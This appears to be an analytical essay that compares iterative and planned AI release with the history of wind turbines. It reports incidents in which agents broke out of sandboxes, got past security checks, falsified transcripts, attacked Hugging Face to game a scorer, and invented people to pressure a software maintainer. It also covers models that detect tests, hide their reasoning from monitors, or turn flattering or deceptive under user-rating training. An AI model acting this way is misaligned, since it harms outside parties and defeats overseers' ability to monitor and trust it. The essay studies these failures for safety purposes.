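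Altman answered in 2023 that waiting can make the jumps larger. If developers hold back while chip factories keep working, unused computing power piles up, and whoever starts again can train a far bigger model at once. Building sooner uses up the surplus and keeps the steps small. The argument is ingenious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to move fast. And a developer can choose how much computing power to add, but not what the model learns from it. OpenAI promised in 2023 to run its evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms. This was a sensible precaution because equal increases in computing power may not bring equal increases in ability.

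OpenAI is careful about the claim that today's failures resemble tomorrow's. It wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". Turbine builders also found that earlier experience was an incomplete guide when they changed the size or the setting. Riisager's braced rotor was sound only while it was small, and experience on land did not prepare Vestas for the salt and damp offshore at Horns Rev. Similarly, people worried that GPT-2 would write convincing propaganda, but even close study of its use would have taught OpenAI little about how to stop an agent breaking into another company's computers.

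Use can reveal faults that tests miss, partly because it involves many more conversations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of producing it, while a service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times daily. As with turbines, this helps only if somebody reports the failures and connects them.

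Iterative deployment can also give society time to adapt, whether or not the developer learns anything. Lawmakers, schools and employers can get used to a weak system before a strong one arrives. But a release can provoke competitors and make the strong one arrive sooner. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes Altman at the DealBook Summit calling the race "a bad thing" and asking for more caution. If each release shortens the wait for the next system, society may have less time to adapt, even if it gets some practice with weaker systems.

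All four claims also assume that people can repair the harm done at each step. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, reports Altman's view that the world must put up with some bad uses of AI but not with "catastrophic risks". Developers therefore need a way to tell in advance which kind of harm a model might do, and experience with weaker models may not provide one.

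Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. The Danish turbine industry did, at least in 1978, when builders sold machines that could not stop themselves in a gale. But Danish owners chose to buy the turbines and put them on their own land, whereas many of the people an AI system might harm have never used it.

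### Proving a system safe first

The most ambitious form of planned release would replace much of this experience with mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

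An AI system that controls the pitch of a turbine's blades would be a fairly easy case. The specification could limit the rotor to 10% above its normal speed. The world model would contain equations for the wind, the blades and the generator, including the sudden loss of the grid connection. The verifier would have to show that the controller keeps the rotor within the limit in every situation those equations allow. If the equations were right, developers would not need to wait for a storm to find out whether the controller worked.

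Boeing's Mod-2 shows why that condition matters. Even a flawless proof would have overestimated the rotor's fatigue life threefold if it had relied on the wind models Boeing's engineers used. Engineers can make a world model deliberately pessimistic, much as Danish builders used thicker steel than their calculations required, but then the verifier will reject some safe systems.

A chatbot is much harder to prove safe than a turbine. Nobody has equations for how a frightened patient will act on medical advice, or a definition of "dangerous advice" precise enough for a proof. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British government research agency, began with specific applications such as running electricity grids. That seems the right place to start. No leading developer yet relies on a proof of safety to release a general-purpose model.

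### A laboratory without products

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned to make no intermediate releases. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they wanted to develop a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without the distraction of revenue targets and commercial products.

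The history of wind turbines gives this idea mixed support. Aerospace contractors with guaranteed profits had little reason to make their turbines reliable. But the pressure to sell led Howden to rush out poorly tested blades, which a company without customers could have kept testing until it was satisfied.

Sutskever has since become less attached to the plan. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), he said he now placed more importance on putting AI into use. He said SSI might release something earlier than planned, partly because superintelligence could take longer to build than he had expected. Even if the company went straight for superintelligence, the release would be gradual. He imagines a superintelligence as a mind that would learn different jobs after its release, rather than one that is already finished.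 The person behind the best-known alternative to iterative deployment now accepts much of the case for it.

SSI still describes itself the same way. In July 2026, a joint press release with NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold, and called SSI a "straight-shot" laboratory with one goal and one product. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and that one of its investors expected a first model within days, but SSI does not seem to have released one.

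Globes also reports speculation, mostly from unnamed experts, that SSI's model can change its own weights as it reads. If so, planned release would be harder to define. A type certificate is useful because later turbines have the same blades as the one the inspector approved, but tests of a model that keeps learning would apply only to the version that left the laboratory.

### Thresholds and restricted access

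Most current practice lies between these positions. The large developers release models frequently, but they also state in advance which abilities would require extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches High capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

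These rules were based partly on experience with earlier releases. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) said its experience of iterative deployment had improved its safety procedures. Risø's engineers similarly approved turbines for several years before they set out a common design standard.

OpenAI retains a lot of discretion. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which is understandable because a standard that depends on competitors' behaviour is not entirely set in advance. However, the standard is now partly outside OpenAI's control, because the company also has to show how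 its practices meet Californian and European rules.

The framework affected OpenAI's training in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, raised concerns about the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

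Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and people outside the company were using it that autumn. The threshold delayed the release and added conditions, but did not prevent it. Whether this counts as planned release depends on how demanding the conditions were, and OpenAI judged that itself. In November it said it was bringing in researchers from METR and Apollo Research, two outside evaluators, to assess its models.

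OpenAI says it borrows the idea of layered safeguards from aerospace, among other industries. Training, filters and monitoring should each catch what the others miss. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently. But they may not fail independently, since a trick that gets past one AI filter could also get past another trained on similar examples. For the same reason, the participants in the 1988 wind research programme asked for two safety systems of different types.

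Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, used staged access in April 2026. It said that Claude Mythos Preview showed a leap in hacking ability, and gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. If so, progress was uneven, but not far beyond what developers could have expected from the trend.

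On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The two months in between gave defenders time to repair their software, which is the kind of adaptation OpenAI calls for in its doctrine. They were probably less useful as a trial of Fable's safeguards, because organisations protecting their own systems have little reason to try to get round a filter as criminals would.

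### Which approach resembles which turbine programme?

We can compare these cases by how much the developer settles before release and how much it puts at risk at each step. Aerospace and Danish builders differed on both.

| Case | Settled before release | Exposed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Danish turbine, 1978 | Little: a static blade test and a few official requirements | One machine, its owner and the neighbours |
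| Growian | Much, mostly by calculation | One very expensive machine, few people |
| GPT-2 | Little: no fixed standard for the next version | Anyone, with no recall, but a weak model |
| Astra | Thresholds and required safeguards | Many users at once, with rollback possible |
| Mythos Preview | The developer's tests and a choice of users | Selected organisations |
| Fable 5 | Tests and safeguards, after the limited release of a similar model | The general public, with rollback possible |
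| Guaranteed-safe AI | Nearly everything, within the world model | Little or much, depending on the application |
| SSI's original plan | In principle everything | Nothing until the end, then possibly a great deal |

Like the Danish approach, OpenAI's doctrine relies on use to improve the next version, but each step can be much larger. Grove-Nielsen sold blades a few sets at a time, so the two accidents of September 1978 destroyed only two turbines. A popular AI model can reach millions of people on its first day, and every copy has the same faults. In that respect, a general release is closer to Howden's 75 turbines in California. However, an AI developer can restore an earlier model much faster than anyone can replace the 225 blades on those turbines.

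The sequence from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 follows the Danish approach more closely. Anthropic kept the class of model roughly constant and widened the group of users, much as Danish builders kept the same rotor when they went from 22 to 30 kilowatts. The source of a new fault is easier to find when only one thing has changed. A company that releases a much more capable model to everyone at once changes both the model and the conditions it works in.

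Guaranteed-safe AI relies on calculation, as the aerospace programmes did, but it need not match their scale. A developer could prove a small controller safe, watch how it performs and correct the world model before attempting anything larger. Juul did roughly this with his wind tunnel and three turbines. Independent checking of the proof also resembles modern type approval more than it resembles the American programme, in which NASA largely assessed machines it had commissioned.

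SSI's original plan has most in common with the aerospace programmes, because it involves a large jump with no customers and no earlier product to learn from. But NASA's engineers published what they learned from their failures, so builders of other turbines could use it. SSI keeps its research secret, so other developers are unlikely to learn from any mistakes it makes.

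## What has real use revealed that tests missed?

OpenAI has been more open than SSI about some of its failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that monitoring a model in use can expose faults that tests miss. It describes an unreleased model that could work on a problem for days without supervision and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model and monitored what it did.

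### A feedback loop inside OpenAI

Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but contest entrants were supposed to post theirs on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. The model followed the contest rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that cut it off from the outside world and then publishing its work. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and evaded a security check that had blocked its first attempt.

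OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. One likely reason is that many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In a long task, hundreds of actions that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user would have refused, though a model that gives up early rarely takes enough actions for this to happen.

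OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that the misbehavior was partly caused by its models becoming worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, so it trained the model to remember them for longer. It also added a monitor that reviewed the whole sequence of actions and could halt the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

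This is a complete feedback loop, much like Grove-Nielsen's after the overspeed failures of 1978, and the replay corresponds to his re-creation of the Herborg accident. But a rotor cut off from the grid in a strong wind speeds up every time, whereas a model may act differently when given the same task again, as OpenAI acknowledges. A replay in which nothing goes wrong may therefore be no evidence that the safeguards work.

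The choice of situations also matters. If OpenAI picked cases that the old safeguards had missed, almost any new system would catch more of them, even one that was no better overall. In one case that the new safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. This did no damage only because the command happened to time out. OpenAI's low rating is still defensible, because the damage would have stayed on that machine.

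The post leaves out how many people used the model, how many tasks they gave it, how often it misbehaved before and after the changes, and how many situations the replay covered. It also has no comparison group, such as similar staff using the same model without the new monitor. OpenAI reports that it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. How reassuring that is depends on the number of tasks. If each task has a probability p of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 tasks and a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A thousand clean tasks would be fairly good evidence against a failure rate above 1 in 300, but almost none against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

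Anthropic has published a rate of this kind from monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, a successor to the Mythos Preview model. The monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or starting other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses and says that they served the user's task rather than any independent goal. An agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. At 0.01% per response, a task with 500 responses would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such case, if the cases occurred independently. The true rate may be well below 0.01%, or higher if the monitoring missed some cases.

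It is debatable how far OpenAI's discoveries came from real use. OpenAI calls the contest entry an internal evaluation, and the private solutions in the second case were stored in an evaluation system. Both main examples therefore come from tasks that resemble tests of ability more than everyday office work. But nobody had designed those tasks to catch a model breaking rules. The staff learned about the problem while watching the model try to do something else, and turbine owners learned about overspeed the same way.

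The contest entry also had effects that a rollback could not reverse. OpenAI withdrew the entry quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time. Fortunately, the information was harmless.

### Tests that models recognise

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Developers could respond by writing more and longer evaluations, as OpenAI did, but this works less well if a model can detect that it is being tested.

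Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside Meta's open-weights model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers. The researchers used linear probes, which classify the text by whether a weighted sum of these numbers is high or low. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. They also classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model's internal numbers already marked those evaluations as artificial. The results show that the internal numbers contain the distinction between tests and real use, but not that the distinction affects what the model does.

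Later models have become better at recognising tests and less likely to say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who only searched the model's output for remarks about being tested would have thought the problem was shrinking.

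AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure does not measure how often the model reached a firm conclusion or behaved differently as a result.

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour. It used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to examine transcripts from its own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a good objection, because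 the direction of the effect determines whether a test overstates or understates the danger.

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, is most concerned that a model might appear harmless during evaluation and behave differently in use. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and in none of those it treats as possible tests. If nine out of ten tests fall in the second group, testers will see harmful actions in only 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of runs, a tenth of the rate in use. Running more of the same tests would not correct this underestimate.

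Danish engineers had to worry about whether a test rig reproduced the loads in a storm, but not about whether a blade would behave differently because it was being tested. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Real use therefore has an additional advantage for AI that it lacked for turbines, because it can reveal behaviour that the model shows only outside tests, provided that the model cannot mistake real use for a test.

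### Did the next version improve?

A large improvement between two versions of Anthropic's Mythos model may be evidence that developers are learning. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach, and put models inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

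A twelvefold fall in about five months is impressive, and it is what iterative deployment should produce, since the fault showed up in one version and had mostly gone from a later one. But suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement may be limited to tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

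Both could be true. Awareness seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Mythos 5 also often treated its surroundings as a simulation and misbehaved anyway. But we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

Developers could rely more on monitoring real use, but AISI finds that this is also getting harder. 凤凰网 summarises a test in which AISI instructed models to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1%, because AISI measured what the model could do on request and Anthropic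 measured what it did without being asked. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox, but better than earlier models at doing so unnoticed.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch more, but only if the model writes the reasoning down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimates would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Developers can only learn from failures that somebody notices, and a thrown turbine blade was much easier to notice than misbehaviour by a model that doesn't write down its reasoning.

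### An evaluation that broke into another company

The attack on Hugging Face began as a pre-release test. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well models can exploit software flaws. The company launched tens of thousands of agents using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

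OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face and got as far as running their own commands on its servers.

Most of the agents that sought ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake and were trying to get a passing score anyway. They had found a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the purposes that the agents gave in their written reasoning suggest that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The reasoning also shows that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they expected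 it to help the other agents.

An evaluation designed to detect only malice would have missed this, because the agents harmed an outside company by pursuing a high score.

The incident also changes what developers can expect from a large test, because the ExploitGym agents were no longer separate trials once they could communicate, unlike the turbines in a large fleet. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds abandoned what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack quickly took part. Running thousands of agents made a rare discovery more likely, and communication then let it spread to agents that would probably never have made it themselves.

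Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including more than a thousand complete transcripts, and accepted no payment from OpenAI. But they spent only six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. The records were also slightly unreliable, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The falsifications were small, and the agents' reasoning suggests they were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people.

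OpenAI published its post about its long-running model a week after the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated. It reported no serious circumvention since access was restored, which presumably refers to staff use under the new safeguards and may be accurate. The unreleased model in the ExploitGym experiments, which the investigators describe as "highly-persistent", may have been the same long-running model. Either way, the post was too reassuring about OpenAI's recent experience. A company can find and fix problems in one part of its work while another part lacks the same protection.

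### When testers remove the safeguards

AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

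AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and did both to measure the most the models could do. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models. Experience with those weaker models had made the testers too relaxed, and AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

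Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulated conditions and found the same pattern (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). The reasons the model gave for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Awareness of a test can evidently lead a model to excuse bad behaviour as well as to behave well. The volunteer whom the agent tried to deceive in July was real, which supports Järviniemi and colleagues' advice that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

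Impossible tasks played a part in both incidents. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, and at OpenAI, most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks they could not complete. In another AISI hacking test, also impossible by accident, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test's own infrastructure. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked outsiders even when it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly, so impossible tasks don't explain everything. But their role is easier to see across several organisations than in one, which is a good argument for sharing incident reports as Danish turbine owners shared their figures.

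The failure also gave AISI feedback on the testing itself, without anyone having to release a model to the public. In response, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened control over internet access, started monitoring runs as they happened and reviewed how it designed the exercises. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of the paused work by 1 October.

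These incidents weaken the case for planned release as well as the case for moving quickly. Testing before release protects the public only if the tests are contained, and we can no longer assume that an unreleased model is contained. A turbine blade that breaks on a test rig does not injure people elsewhere. A model under test may have fewer safeguards than the version customers get, because testers want to find out what it could do without them. A developer that delays a release for more testing therefore also prolongs the period in which people run the model in its least restricted form. The extra tests may well be worth doing, but they need to be contained.

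Cotra, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. Her prediction is speculative, but AISI's results on monitoring make it more plausible than it sounds, since a more capable model could do the same thing and leave fewer traces.

No study appears to directly compare the safety of iterative and planned release. Researchers would need models of similar ability, released in different ways to similar users, and a count of harm that included incidents during testing. The Danish and American turbines in California came fairly close to this, but AI companies offer nothing like it. They also tend to hold back the models that worry them most, so a simple count of incidents could make careful releases look more dangerous than careless ones.

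## When does feedback from users make AI less safe?

When a Danish owner reported low output or a cracked blade, the report did not change any other turbine, so the next report was just as informative. Reports from AI users can work the same way. But developers also train models on users' approval, and this training changes a model so that it gets more approval, whether or not its answers improve.

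California's tax credits rewarded wind developers for investing rather than for producing electricity. Training puts similar pressure on a model to pursue what is rewarded, and does so many thousands of times.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to sell candles. The chatbot could say that the plan doesn't make financial sense, or it could call the plan brave. The user then rates the answer it gives with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

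Most answers get no rating, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate any answer. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the chatbot's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. If flattering answers about the candles tend to score higher, the chatbot will be slightly more likely to flatter the next person with a business plan.

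The score is a proxy for the quality of the answer, which the developer can't measure directly. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on detecting cheating by models, defines reward hacking as maximising the proxy through loopholes while doing poorly on the true reward. For example, a reward model may give higher scores to long answers or a certain style because these often go along with good answers.

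R̂ and R tend to rise together at first, because a chatbot that makes many mistakes can please users by making fewer. Later, the easiest remaining ways to raise R̂ may be to praise users' plans and agree with their errors. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. R̂ then keeps rising while R stalls or falls, and a developer who looks only at ratings will see steady progress.

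### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong. OpenAI published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

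The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

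Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer about the candles 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, so training now pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

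OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
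| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers thought it slightly off |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The expert testers did not explicitly raise it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether this vague unease should outweigh good test results and satisfied users. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts.

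He seems right, and the user trial was probably the more misleading of the two. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to get, so a good result was likely even if the model had become worse.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, so users had the old model back about five days after the release began.

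The rollback was a very good repair. It took OpenAI about a day and required nothing of customers, whereas replacing Vestas's faulty blades had taken months and ruined the company that made them. But restoring the model did not help anyone who had already quit a job or broken with a relative after ChatGPT encouraged them to. OpenAI admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

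The rollback was also quick because the flattery was obvious. Milder flattery could have received the same good ratings, prompted few complaints and stayed in the product for months.

Feedback from users helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. Their ratings went into training, where each one slightly raised or lowered the value of a kind of answer. Users also described what was wrong in complaints, which OpenAI's staff read.

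OpenAI's proposed remedies differ in how well they deal with this. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better proxy than their instant reactions, but people can be content for years with advice that harms them. In its second account, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. This is more useful because it gives a veto to people whose opinions did not train the model. It also brings OpenAI's procedure a little closer to planned release.

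### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on user ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, they marked especially good and bad conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings before the next round.

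The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In one, the user wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it. In another, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the third, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions users were considering, and in the fourth, to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

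In those experiments every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to 2% in the conversations about harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Training on user approval could teach a chatbot to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users even if they make up only 2% of its users. Suppose 90% of ordinary users approve of sensible advice, compared with 30% of vulnerable users, and that 90% of vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement. If the chatbot gives everyone sensible advice, average approval is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30% = 88.8%. If it gives vulnerable users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice, average approval rises to 90%.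 Training rewards this increase, though a manager looking at the average would hardly notice it.

The obvious precautions worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs, but the harmful behaviour remained. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove bad conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Customers might never notice this, whereas they would have found out about a false booking when they reached the airport.

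Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved its scores but did not eliminate the harmful behaviour, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the chatbot had become safer.

This early result comes from small models and simulated users. Williams and colleagues say that a study with real users would have been expensive and perhaps unethical, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. We can learn little about current products from the exact rates, but the incentive exists wherever some users reward answers that harm them and the model can distinguish them from other users. Chatbots that remember past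 conversations make such users easier to recognise.

### Training on what users choose to keep

A company that ignores the thumbs-up button can still train its next model on users' approval. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. People ask a model for code, essays or plans, throw away the results they dislike and publish some of the rest. The developer of the next model then trains it on text collected from the web, including these results. GPT-3.5 learned partly from GPT-3's output in this way.

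Corrêa and colleagues prove that training a model on the texts that users kept amounts to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a standard method, changes the model's weights in the direction that would make each answer more likely, multiplied by the answer's reward. If every kept text has a reward of 1 and every discarded text a reward of 0, the discarded texts contribute nothing, and the method makes the kept texts more likely, just as ordinary training on them does. The equivalence still holds when the training data includes texts from earlier models, as long as the formula weights those texts to allow for their different origin.

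The researchers tested the effect with Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. It tried to solve 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing robot vehicles on Mars, and pushing boxes around a grid. A computer program took the place of the users and kept only the correct solutions, or the shortest correct one if a puzzle had several. The researchers trained the model on these solutions and repeated the process five times. The fifth generation solved about three times as many block and box puzzles as the original model, and five times as many Mars puzzles.

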